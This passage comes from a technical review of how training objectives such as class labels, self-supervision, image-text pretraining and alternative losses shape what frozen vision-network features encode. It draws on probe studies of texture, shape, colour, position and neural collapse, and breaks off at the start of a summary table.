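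| Frozen network | Pretraining | 31 answers | Ten groups | New noise | New recolouring | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | supervised, ImageNet-1k | 94.1 | 79.1 | 61.1 | 50.7 | 41.9 |
| SimCLR | self-supervised | 93.1 | 87.3 | 59.6 | 33.1 | 54.3 |
| MAE | self-supervised | 97.7 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 21.7 | 28.9 |
| CAN | self-supervised | 98.3 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 22.8 | 49.3 |
| CLIP | image-text | 96.5 | 91.0 | 76.6 | 51.8 | 86.2 |
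| ALIGN | image-text | 96.7 | 89.2 | 85.7 | 30.3 | 69.6 |

Training on class labels leaves most of this information in place, since a probe on the supervised network's features reached 94.1%. That probe had a hidden layer of 2,048 units, so its accuracy does not show that the alterations are linearly decodable. On SimCLR's features, a linear probe reached 88.2% and a probe with a very large hidden layer reached 93.6%, so the difference may be modest for the supervised network too. Rashtchian and colleagues did not test an untrained network, which might also do well on several of these alterations, because a wall of grinning faces, for example, changes every picture in much the same way. So training on labels may have preserved this information without adding any.

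New alterations separate the networks much more clearly. CLIP's features let the probe recognise 86.2% of pictures in new styles, about twice as many as the supervised features did. The supervised network saw about 1.3 million pictures and the others at least 300 million, so this gap may come from the amount of data rather than the labels. But MAE did even worse than the supervised network on new styles, despite its much larger collection. SimCLR, MAE and CAN share an architecture and a pretraining collection, so the differences between them come from the training method. SimCLR's method rewards ignoring changes of colour, and its probe mistook 45% of the pictures with one kind of hue shift for unaltered ones.

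The features may contain information about a new style even when the probe fails to recognise it. With every network, the probe recognised at least 99.9% of pictures in each of the six styles it had trained on. With the supervised features, it then recognised 79% of pictures in the style of a landscape by Amadeo de Souza-Cardoso, but only 6% of those in the style of a painting of candies. The probe had learned what separates its six training styles from everything else, and that rule applied to only some new styles. Anyone who wants to detect manipulated pictures this way should train the probe on examples of every kind of manipulation they expect.

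Rashtchian and colleagues trained one small network on the supervised features to predict both a picture's alteration and its ImageNet class. It identified 93.1% of the alterations and was almost as accurate on the classes of unaltered pictures as a similar network that predicted only the class (77.7% against 77.8%).

A probe can read style easily from features even when style has almost no effect on which pictures have similar features. *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style*, a University of Toronto research poster, tested five frozen vision transformers, one of them supervised, on pictures of everyday objects repainted in 1,000 artistic styles. In the late layers of all five, a picture's nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar features, had the same style less than 1% of the time. After the researchers trained a linear map to bring pictures of the same style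 together, the match rate rose to about 88%. The poster does not attribute the 88% to a particular network, so it should not be quoted as a result for supervised features. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to judge features by their nearest neighbours alone. Kutluozen and colleagues designed their reverse test to detect such cases.

### Texture against shape

The best-known claim about how ImageNet networks treat appearance is that they recognise objects by texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and four ImageNet networks sorted the pictures into 16 everyday categories.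 Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1% of the time. AlexNet was the most evenly split network, choosing the shape 42.9% of the time.

Training on ImageNet's labels does little to make a network use overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues report results for networks that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot relate distant parts of a picture. The right class was still among these networks' top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 architecture does not force a preference for texture. When the researchers trained one on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the class, it classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

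Much simpler changes to the training pictures can also make networks favour shape over texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, added colour distortion, blur and noise, cropped the pictures less severely and trained for longer. The share of shape choices rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. They also tested SimCLR, which learns without labels, and it chose the shape 37.0% of the time. A supervised network chose the shape 40.4% of the time when trained with the same kinds of alterations as SimCLR and 21.9% of the time with the usual ones, so the alterations seem to have mattered more than whether the network had labels.

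### What a classifier relies on and what its features contain

These experiments measure which cue determines the classifier's prediction. Hermann and colleagues also measured what information the features contain. They froze an AlexNet and a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and fitted linear probes to the last convolutional layer of each. The probes were trained to classify either the shape or the texture in pictures where the two conflict, and chance accuracy was 6.25%. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how often the network's own prediction matched each cue, and the last two show the probes' accuracy, all in per cent.

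| Network | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture | Probe for shape | Probe for texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 | 32.1 | 77.9 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3 | 41.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |

AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape, yet probes could decode shape more easily than texture from its features. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on images whose shape and texture conflicted, while the classifiers were trained only on photographs. Still, the probes could not have decoded shape if the features did not contain it. Shape was harder to decode after ResNet-50's final average pooling, so the commonly used penultimate-layer features contain less linearly decodable shape information.

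A small example shows how the two measurements can come apart. Suppose a classifier has to decide between elephant and cat. Let $t$ be +1 for an elephant's texture and −1 for a cat's, and let $s$ be the same for the shape. The features contain both numbers, and the last layer answers "elephant" whenever

$$3t + s > 0$$

On a normal photograph the two cues agree, so the classifier answers correctly. On a cat with elephant skin the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, so it answers "elephant". The classifier follows texture whenever the cues conflict, but a linear probe can still read the shape $s$ from its features without error. Swapping the weights 3 and 1 would reverse all its answers to conflicting pictures without changing the features.

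*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that retraining only the last layer of ImageNet models can make them rely less on texture and background. A texture-biased classifier can therefore still provide good features for a task that depends on shape. How good they are depends on how much detail about shape the task requires. Naming the shape of a whole picture requires little, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shape or Texture* that one label per picture cannot show how well the features encode an object's shape pixel by pixel.

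Researchers also disagree about how much these classifiers rely on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered pictures. They smoothed away texture with a filter that keeps strong edges, and removed colour by turning pictures grey. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, using a 3 by 3 grid for the overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shapes of parts.

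| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy on images without much texture. This is consistent with the earlier result, because pictures with conflicting cues test which cue prevails, not whether the classifier can do without one of them. In the elephant example, texture wins every conflict, but if $t$ is 0, the classifier still gets the right answer from shape alone.

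Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used "textures" that included pictures of many bottles side by side, and Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's outline as local shape. They also object that style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, giving it more area than the shape, and that people answered by clicking on silhouette-like icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

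Their method has weaknesses too. Shuffling the pieces adds straight edges that were not in the original photograph, and some of the drop to 27.6% may come from those edges. Modern training recipes often cut or mask parts of the picture, which may prepare a network for this test. The safest reading of both papers is that a ResNet-50 with basic training depends heavily on small-scale structure, whatever one calls it. That dependence also varies with the task. ResNet-50s that Burgert and colleagues trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

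### Colours, parts and digits by way of CLIP

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found a way to test for named attributes without any labelled examples. CLIP can compare a picture with a phrase such as "a photo of something with banded texture". Other networks have no such link to words, so the researchers fitted a linear map from each network's features $f(x)$ to CLIP's features $g(x)$ for the same ImageNet photographs, minimising

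$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert W^{\top} f(x_i) + b - g(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

A new picture goes through the frozen network and the map, and the answer is the phrase whose vector is most similar to the result.

Most of the networks tested, both supervised and self-supervised, recognised textures, colours and simple shapes far better than chance. Most also recognised colours better than the CLIP model that supplied the word vectors. The colour test had 11 plain patches, one for each colour, so each patch accounts for about nine percentage points of the score. The shape test had only five classes, including circle, star and triangle.

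Colour was harder to recognise in photographs. Moayeri and colleagues used the features of a ResNet-50 to score 28 attributes on ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.8, so a picture with the attribute ranked above one without it 80% of the time. Parts of objects scored close to perfect, while colours were the least reliable. The high scores for parts may be largely due to the classes, though. A linear classifier given only the true attributes identifies the class 94.5% of the time, so attributes and classes are closely linked in this dataset. A network that recognised an aeroplane could predict wings without separately representing them. Colour varies more within a class, so recognising the class helps less in predicting it.

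Most networks did only slightly better than chance on written digits. The features may lack this information, but the problem could also be the map, which the researchers fitted to ImageNet photographs, where telling digits apart is rarely useful. It could also be CLIP's vectors for the digits, since CLIP itself struggled with this task. One could conclude that the features lack the information only if a linear probe trained on labelled digits also failed.

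The choice of map alone can change the results considerably. Moayeri and colleagues also tried maps fitted to predict ImageNet classes, for two ResNets and two vision transformers. With the same frozen features, accuracy fell by an average of 11 points on tasks unrelated to ImageNet, which included hair colour in celebrity portraits, textures, colours, shapes and house numbers. A good score is more informative than a poor one, which may reflect the map rather than the features. The map is linear and trained without labels from the task, so a good score means that a linear function of the features can predict the attribute.

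### Which of three objects is the odd one out

Some target properties exist only in people's judgements. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) used a large set of people's answers about which of three pictured objects is the odd one out. To test a network on the same task, they found the two pictures with the most similar features and treated the third as the odd one out. Guessing is right a third of the time, and because people often disagree with each other, even a perfect predictor would reach only 67.2%.

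ImageNet accuracy barely correlates with how well a network does on this task (r = 0.099). It did predict success when the researchers built similar questions from the broad categories of CIFAR-100, so the question format does not explain the weak correlation. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones of the same family, and different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, but the scores of ResNet-50s trained with different objectives differed substantially.

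Raw similarity gives every direction in the features a fixed weight, which may not suit the judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also trained a linear transformation of the features on some of the human answers. This raised scores and narrowed the differences between training objectives, but scores still correlated only weakly with ImageNet accuracy (r = 0.222). With this transformation, the best networks scored 60% to 61.5%. They were the networks trained on captioned pictures and a very large vision transformer trained on JFT-3B, a huge labelled collection. The transformer learned from class labels, so training on labels does not in itself prevent a good match with human judgements. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images and gave similar results, so more pictures may not be enough to close the remaining gap.

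The match also depends on the kind of object. The researchers took a model that describes the human answers with 45 dimensions, such as vehicles and sports equipment, and tried to predict each dimension from the features. For most networks, R² was above 0.7 on the dimensions that matter most to people and lower on less important ones, such as sports and royal objects. On one animal dimension, networks pretrained on ImageNet did clearly worst when judged by raw similarity, even though ImageNet contains many animals. Learning to separate 120 dog breeds may push apart animals that people consider alike.

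### What people say about objects

An odd-one-out answer does not show why someone found two objects similar. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) tested for the reasons more directly, using 278 attributes that people associate with objects, such as "is green", "is dangerous" and "tastes good". They used GPT-4o, a language model, to label which attributes apply to each of 1,854 kinds of object. They averaged a network's features over many photographs of each kind, then trained a linear probe for each attribute and tested it on kinds of object left out of its training.

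The first score in the table is F1, which combines the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Oneata and colleagues subtracted the F1 expected from guessing by frequency and called the difference selectivity, but they did not use a control task like Hewitt and Liang's. The second score, where lower is better, is the typical error in predicting how strongly people associate 155 kinds of object with 65 aspects of experience, such as brightness or pain.

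| Frozen network | Pretraining | Attributes, F1 above chance | Ratings, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP's architecture | none (random weights) | 15.4 | 1.43 |
| MaxViT | supervised, ImageNet-1k | 29.0 | 1.37 |
| MAE | self-supervised, ImageNet-1k | 35.6 | 0.94 |
| MaxViT | supervised, ImageNet-21k | 43.3 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | self-supervised, 142 million pictures | 44.5 | 0.80 |
| CLIP | image-text | 48.4 | 0.74 |
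| SigLIP | image-text | 50.1 | 0.71 |

The supervised ImageNet-1k network is the weakest of the trained models on both measures. GloVe, an old method that represents words by the words that appear near them in text, does better without any images (39.1 and 0.89). Training the same supervised design on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k adds 14 points on the attributes, twice the gap between the ImageNet-21k version and SigLIP.

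Oneata and colleagues suspect that training on labels is itself harmful, because Swin-V2, which they describe as self-supervised on ImageNet-21k, scored 47.0. This is weak evidence, since Swin-V2 also has a different architecture and leads the larger MaxViT by less than four points. The error of 1.37 on the ratings also needs caution, because the probes could easily overfit with no penalty on their weights and only about 124 kinds of object to learn from.

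Higher scores also do not prove that a network's features contain the attribute. Nearly everything that "tastes good" is food, so a probe can score well by recognising food. Across attributes, probes did better when most of the objects with the attribute belonged to one broad category, with a correlation of 0.41 for the ImageNet-1k network and 0.59 for CLIP. Testing the probe on distinguishing sweet foods from savoury ones would remove that shortcut.

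## Choosing a training objective: what each keeps and discards

A linear probe can often recover an object's position and colour from a network trained on ImageNet's labels, even though the labels record neither. Training on these labels makes the features of same-class images more similar, which weakens any property that varies within a class. Ordinary ImageNet training does this without coming close to removing these properties, but a small change to the loss can make the effect much stronger. Self-supervised training doesn't use classes, and tends to weaken whatever differs between altered versions of the same photograph.

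### If the features depended only on the class

Imagine that training went as far as it could, so that all pictures of lemons had identical features, and so did all pictures of cars. A probe would then have to give the same answer for every lemon. Its best answer is the commonest value among lemons, so its highest possible accuracy is

$$A = \sum_c P(c)\,\max_v P(v \mid c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of pictures in class $c$, and $P(v \mid c)$ is the share of that class with value $v$ of the property.

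Suppose 90% of lemons are yellow and 80% of cars are not, with equal numbers of each. The probe predicts "yellow" for every lemon and "not yellow" for every car, so it is correct 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 85% of the time. Always predicting "yellow" would be correct only 55% of the time. The probe therefore seems to detect colour, although it can't distinguish a yellow car from a red one. But position doesn't depend on the class. If half the lemons and half the cars are on the left, the probe predicts left or right correctly 50% of the time, which is chance.

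When a probe predicts a quantity from the class alone, the best possible R² is the share of the quantity's variance that lies between the class averages. Suppose banana pictures show 6 bananas on average, with a variance of 5, and chair pictures show 2 chairs on average, with a variance of 1. With equal numbers of banana and chair pictures, the variance between the averages is 4 and the average variance within a class is 3, so the best R² is 4/7, or 0.57. A probe could get that score from features that represent the class but not the number of objects.

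This figure is a useful baseline, and anyone with class labels for the test pictures can compute it without a network. In the example, a probe that scores 85% on yellow may only be recognising lemons and cars, but one that scores 95% must be using the colour of individual objects.

### How close real networks come

Papyan, Han and Donoho found that classifiers can approach this extreme, and named it neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They kept training networks that already classified every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall because the network can assign higher probabilities to the correct classes. The features of each class move closer to their average, and the class averages spread out until they are all equally far apart. Each class's row of weights in the last layer lines up with the average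 for that class, and the network comes to choose the class with the nearest average.

Spacing all classes equally would erase similarities between classes as well as differences within them. For example, a tabby cat would be as far from a tiger cat as from a bus.

Ordinary ImageNet networks don't get that far. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen, Lee and Norouzi trained ResNet-50s that still misclassified 6.4% of their own training pictures when training ended. To measure how tightly the features of each class cluster, they used an index of class separation:

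$$S = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the features of two pictures from the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. $S$ is 0 if pictures of the same class are, on average, no closer together than pictures in general, and 1 under complete collapse.

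For ResNet-50s trained with the usual softmax cross-entropy loss, $S$ was 0.349. When all feature vectors are scaled to the same length, $S$ is also the share of their variance that class explains, so about 65% of the variance comes from differences between images of the same class. That variance could reflect colour, position and number, but $S$ doesn't measure whether it does. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) likewise concludes that the feature layers of real networks do not support the idea of full collapse.

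Partial collapse may still matter for new tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) describes three networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Each had an encoder followed by a two-layer projector. An added term in the loss kept the encoder's features from clustering, while the projector had fixed weights chosen to encourage collapse. The researchers fitted probes to both parts on eight other datasets, including images of birds, flowers and aircraft.

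| Network | Relative spread within classes, encoder | Same, projector | Error on new tasks (%), encoder | Same, projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 2.18 | 0.39 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.76 | 0.34 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| ViT-Tiny | 5.77 | 2.75 | 52.6 | 63.5 |

The more collapsed features were worse in every case, but the projector also differs from the encoder in depth and has fixed weights. Comparing the new method with normal training is more informative, and the results are mixed. The method cut the error from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17, but only from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 52.6% for ViT-Tiny. Even for VGG17, it worked only after the researchers replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages over a batch of pictures. With batch normalisation, the error was 52.0%.

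Collapsed features do help flag pictures unlike anything in the training classes. Harun and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of pictures from the familiar classes. With VGG17's projector, it also wrongly accepted 65% of pictures from other datasets, compared with 88% with the encoder.

### Properties that the labels leave out

In photographs, an object's colour, texture and outline are related to its class and to each other, which makes it hard to see how training affects each one. Hermann and Lampinen (*What shapes feature representations?*, 2020) therefore generated 100,000 pictures that combined ten outlines, ten textures and ten colours in every possible way, at random positions and angles. They trained AlexNets and ResNet-50s from scratch, each to classify one of the three properties. Each training set had 3,430 pictures, with seven values of each property varying independently.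 They then used linear probes to predict all three properties from the networks' upper layers, where chance accuracy was 14.3%.

Probes could read colour, outline and texture well above chance from untrained networks. Colour was easiest, followed by outline and then texture, and a probe could read colour perfectly from a ResNet-50 with random weights. Training a network to name one property made that property easier to read, unless the score was already perfect. The other two became harder to read but remained above chance.

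The same happened with pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. A probe on an untrained AlexNet's last convolutional layer could name either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training the network to name one letter made the probe less accurate on the other.

A property can therefore score above chance even after training has partly erased it, and only a comparison with the untrained network would reveal the loss.

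Hermann and Lampinen also made datasets in which two properties predicted the label equally well, for instance because every triangle was red. The networks favoured colour over outline and outline over texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, outline became harder to decode than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. Training can thus weaken the representation of a property that is relevant to the labels if an easier property predicts them equally well.

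Weaker correlations with the label did little to preserve a property. When the label depended on one property, training made a second property that matched it in half the pictures harder to read, by about as much as it did an unrelated one. Training made the second property slightly easier to read only when the two matched in 90% of pictures.

A network can even rely more on an easy cue than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen showed this with a small network that received strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of pictures. The network relied more on an easily extracted cue that predicted the label 80% of the time than on one that predicted it 90% of the time but required a nonlinear combination of the inputs.

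Networks trained on ImageNet probably also rely more on properties that are easy to extract, but they may rank those properties differently. The networks here relied more on outline than texture, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found that an ImageNet ResNet-50 mostly classifies by texture when the two conflict. How easy a property is to extract depends on the pictures, and a drawn figure with a clean edge has a much more obvious outline than a cat in long grass.

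Training on labels can also strengthen properties that the labels omit. In the experiment by Yamins and colleagues, position became easier to read from the network's features during training, probably because a network has to locate an object in a cluttered scene to name it. Colour, by contrast, isn't needed to name the outline of a drawn figure. Training is therefore most likely to keep a property if the network needs it to predict the label.

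### Nine losses with the same architecture

The choice of loss can make a large difference even when the labels, images and architecture stay the same. Kornblith, Chen, Lee and Norouzi trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine losses, then fitted logistic regressions to the frozen penultimate-layer features.

Most of the alternatives are small changes to softmax cross-entropy. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 100% to about 90% and spreads the rest over all classes. Dropout here applies only to the penultimate layer. An extra L2 penalty keeps the last layer's weights small, a score penalty keeps the class scores small, and score normalisation fixes the overall size of the scores. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error trains the scores towards fixed target values. Cosine softmax computes each score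 from the angle between the features and the weights for that class.

The table lists the losses in order of class separation. All other figures are percentage accuracies, and those in the last column are averages over three networks.

| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Birds, frozen | Pets, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 55.4 | 92.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
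| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 53.6 | 92.9 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.427 | 77.9 | 73.4 | 52.3 | 92.5 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 92.6 | 54.7 | 91.2 |
| Score normalisation | 0.517 | 77.8 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 92.0 | 45.4 | 91.2 |
| Extra L2 penalty | 0.572 | 77.7 | 70.6 | 51.5 | 92.4 | 50.3 | 91.5 |
| Score penalty | 0.601 | 77.7 | 68.1 | 48.1 | 92.3 | 48.3 | 91.2 |
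| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 45.4 | 91.1 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Compared with the standard loss, cosine softmax raises ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points but lowers accuracy with frozen features on car models by 23.6 points. Every alternative matches or beats the standard loss on ImageNet but gives worse frozen features for food, birds and cars. Across the nine losses, greater class separation goes with lower average accuracy on the new datasets (rank correlation −0.93). The same pattern appeared with Inception v3, where cosine softmax cut accuracy on cars from 64.4% to 38.0%. The standard loss also gave the best features for chest X-rays. This sensitivity to the loss helps explain why ImageNet accuracy is such a poor guide to the quality of frozen features from publicly available networks.

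The class-only calculation, which translates an ImageNet classifier's answers into the new categories, gives 71.2% accuracy on pets and 4.0% on cars. This gap suggests why performance drops so much more on cars than on pets. Most of the differences between car models lie within a single ImageNet class, whereas 25 of the 37 breeds in the pets dataset are themselves ImageNet classes.

Greater separation also helps when the classes stay the same. The researchers fitted a new classifier for the original 1,000 classes, using 40,000 ImageNet pictures that the networks had not trained on. Features from the standard loss did worst, and those with greater separation did substantially better.

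### How a loss pulls a class together

Cosine softmax shows most clearly how a loss controls class separation. The score for class $k$ is

$$z_k = \frac{\cos(w_k, x)}{\tau} + b_k$$

where $w_k$ holds the weights for that class and $\tau$ is a constant called the temperature. With ordinary softmax, a network can become more confident by making its scores larger, without changing the direction of the features. Here the cosine cannot exceed 1, so the network has to turn the features towards the weights for the correct class.

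How far it has to turn them depends on the temperature. As a simplified case, suppose the cosine is $c$ for the correct class and 0 for the other 999, and ignore the constants $b_k$. The correct class then gets the probability

$$p = \frac{e^{c/\tau}}{e^{c/\tau} + 999}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine of 0.1 is enough for a probability of 96%. At 0.05, the same probability requires a cosine of 0.5. If the feature vector has length 1, a cosine of $c$ leaves $1 - c^2$ of its squared length for everything else, which is 99% at the lower temperature and 75% at the higher one. A higher temperature therefore leaves less room for differences between pictures of the same class.

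The experiments follow this pattern:

| Temperature | Class separation | ImageNet | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.236 | 74.9 | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.358 | 77.0 | 72.1 | 58.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.562 | 77.6 | 66.0 | 45.1 |
| 0.06 | 0.693 | 77.5 | 60.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.08 | 0.770 | 77.6 | 53.7 | 25.7 |

Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08 hardly changes ImageNet accuracy but lowers accuracy on cars by almost 20 points, so higher ImageNet accuracy isn't itself the cause of the harm. At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has about the same ImageNet accuracy and class separation as the standard loss, and its features are almost as good for cars (58.5% against 60.3%). Class separation therefore probably matters more than the exact formula of the loss.

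Some ways of improving an ImageNet classifier barely change class separation. Adding AutoAugment, a stronger set of image alterations, to training with the standard loss raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but separation only from 0.349 to 0.353.

All of these tests concern categories. By the class-only argument, high-separation losses should also make colour, pose and number harder to read from the features, but the nine-loss experiments did not test any of these properties. Anyone who needs one of them is probably safer avoiding such losses until this is tested directly.

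### The damage is in the last layers

After fine-tuning, the difference on cars disappears, and both the standard loss and cosine softmax reach 91.3%. Kornblith, Chen, Lee and Norouzi looked for the reason by comparing the networks layer by layer with CKA, the similarity index that Shkolnikov also used. Most layers were very similar regardless of the training loss. Consistent differences appeared only from about the 13th of ResNet-50's 16 blocks onward.

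The number of active features followed the same pattern. In the penultimate layer, 92.8% of values were above zero with the standard loss, but fewer than 25% were with score normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error. In the first three of the network's four stages, this percentage differed little between losses.

A loss acts on the class scores, and the layers just before the scores can do the final sorting into classes without much change to earlier layers. Fine-tuning changes those late layers the most, so it can undo much of the damage, but not always all of it. On scenes, fine-tuned accuracy was 63.4% after training with the standard loss and 56.9% after cosine softmax. This gap accounts for most of the drop in average accuracy across eight datasets, from 86.2% to 85.1%.

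### What survives training without labels

Self-supervised training that matches altered versions of a photograph does not specifically favour the properties that define a class. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* that such training preserves properties that are stable across the altered versions.

Take a yes-or-no property $Y$ with values +1 and −1, each true of half the pictures. For a picture $x$, let $\eta(x)$ be the average of $Y$ over all pictures that look like $x$. It is +1 if the picture shows for certain that a person is smiling, and 0 if it gives no clue. Luthra and colleagues define the captured posterior energy of $r$ features $F$ as

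$$B(F) = \lVert \Pi_F\,\eta \rVert^2$$

where $\Pi_F\,\eta$ is the closest approximation to $\eta$ that a weighted sum of the features can give, and the squared length is the average of its square over all pictures. If the features have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, this simplifies to

$$B(F) = \lVert \mathbb{E}[\,Y F(X)\,] \rVert^2$$

To compute $B$, one multiplies each feature by the property, averages over pictures, squares each average and adds up the squares. For such a property, $B$ equals the R² of the best linear regression probe. It is 0 if no linear probe can predict the property at all and 1 if one can predict it perfectly.

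The next step is to find out which features the training produces. Luthra and colleagues study an idealised objective that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(X^{(1)})\cdot F(X^{(2)})\right]$$

where $X^{(1)}$ and $X^{(2)}$ are two altered versions of the same picture. The features must again be uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise the network could give every picture the same features. For a single feature, the quantity to maximise is the correlation between its values on the two versions. The best $r$ features are therefore the $r$ most stable ones, $\psi_1$ to $\psi_r$, and for any property

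$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \left(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X)\,\psi_j(X)]\right)^2$$

Suppose pictures of faces have three independent features that track smiling, glasses and hair colour. Their correlations across the altered versions are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, with hair colour lowest because the alterations change colours. A network with room for two features keeps smiling and glasses, so $B$ for hair colour is close to 0. A network with room for three also keeps hair colour. A network with enough room can therefore keep a property that is somewhat unstable across the alterations.

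Left and right are an extreme case. Many recipes mirror each version of a picture half the time, so the side an object is on in one version has zero correlation with its side in the other. The idealised objective therefore gives no reason to keep this property. Real networks can keep more than this suggests. Kutluozen and colleagues, for example, read position well from DINOv2 and DINOv3. One reason may be that people usually take features from a layer before the one the objective acts on. Supervised recipes, including the one behind the nine-loss comparison, mirror pictures too, so this pressure also exists in training with labels.

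### From stability to few examples

Luthra and colleagues also connect $B$ to accuracy with few labelled examples. Their classifier averages the features of $m$ examples with the property and $m$ without it, and assigns a new picture to the nearer average. For uncorrelated features with mean 0 and variance 1, its expected error is at most

$$1 - B + \frac{r - B}{m} + \frac{1 - B}{1 - B + 2mB}$$

For $B$ = 0.8, 20 features and 1,000 examples of each kind, the three terms are 0.2, 0.0192 and 0.0001, so the error is at most about 0.22. With 100 examples of each kind the bound is 0.39, and with 10 it is above 1, which is useless. More examples can't bring the bound below $1 - B$.

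The actual error may be far lower, because the formula has to hold for any distribution of features. If the features followed a bell curve along the line between the two averages, the error in this example would approach 2% as the number of examples grew.

The features need not collapse for this to work. One can add the variances of the two groups and divide by the squared distance between their averages. With $B$ = 0.8 and 20 features, this ratio is 0.125 along the line between the averages, but 12 over all directions together. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti describe this pattern in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). A supervised network under complete collapse would have no variance within a class in any direction, whereas a self-supervised one can separate smiling from unsmiling faces cleanly and leave nearly all its other directions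 free to vary with hair, glasses and lighting.

### The test on faces

Luthra and colleagues tested the theory on CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained two self-supervised ResNet-50s on CelebA's faces and also used three self-supervised networks already trained on ImageNet-1k. They then varied the number of features by keeping only the most stable ones, which they identified without attribute labels.

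The features preserved some attributes much better than others. The most readable attributes approached $B$ = 1 with a moderate number of features, while the average over all 40 stayed clearly lower. Trained networks outperformed untrained ones over a wide range of feature counts. The error of the nearest-average classifier fell as $B$ rose and never exceeded the theoretical limit.

For the attribute that separates men from women, the limit was 0.49 with one example of each kind, 0.25 with five and 0.16 with 500. Three earlier formulas gave limits above 2 even with 500 examples, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The new limit is never lower than $1 - B$, so a limit of 0.16 means $B$ was at least 0.84 for this attribute.

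In the ImageNet networks, the most stable directions contained most of the attribute information that a linear probe could recover. The median difference in $B$ between those directions and the full set of features was less than 0.05. This supports the theory, but it does not show that instability removes a property, because the researchers looked for stable directions only among features each network had already learned. A direct test would be to train the same network with and without colour changes and compare $B$ for hair colour. Luthra and colleagues mention hair colour only as an illustration.

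Other evidence is indirect. Moummad and colleagues found that greyscale and blur harmed their plant features, and Rashtchian and colleagues had difficulty detecting hue shifts from SimCLR's features. Both results fit the theory, but neither study measured $B$.

### What each objective is likely to lose

Some of these entries are predictions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Training objective | Features are likely to lose | Strength of the evidence |
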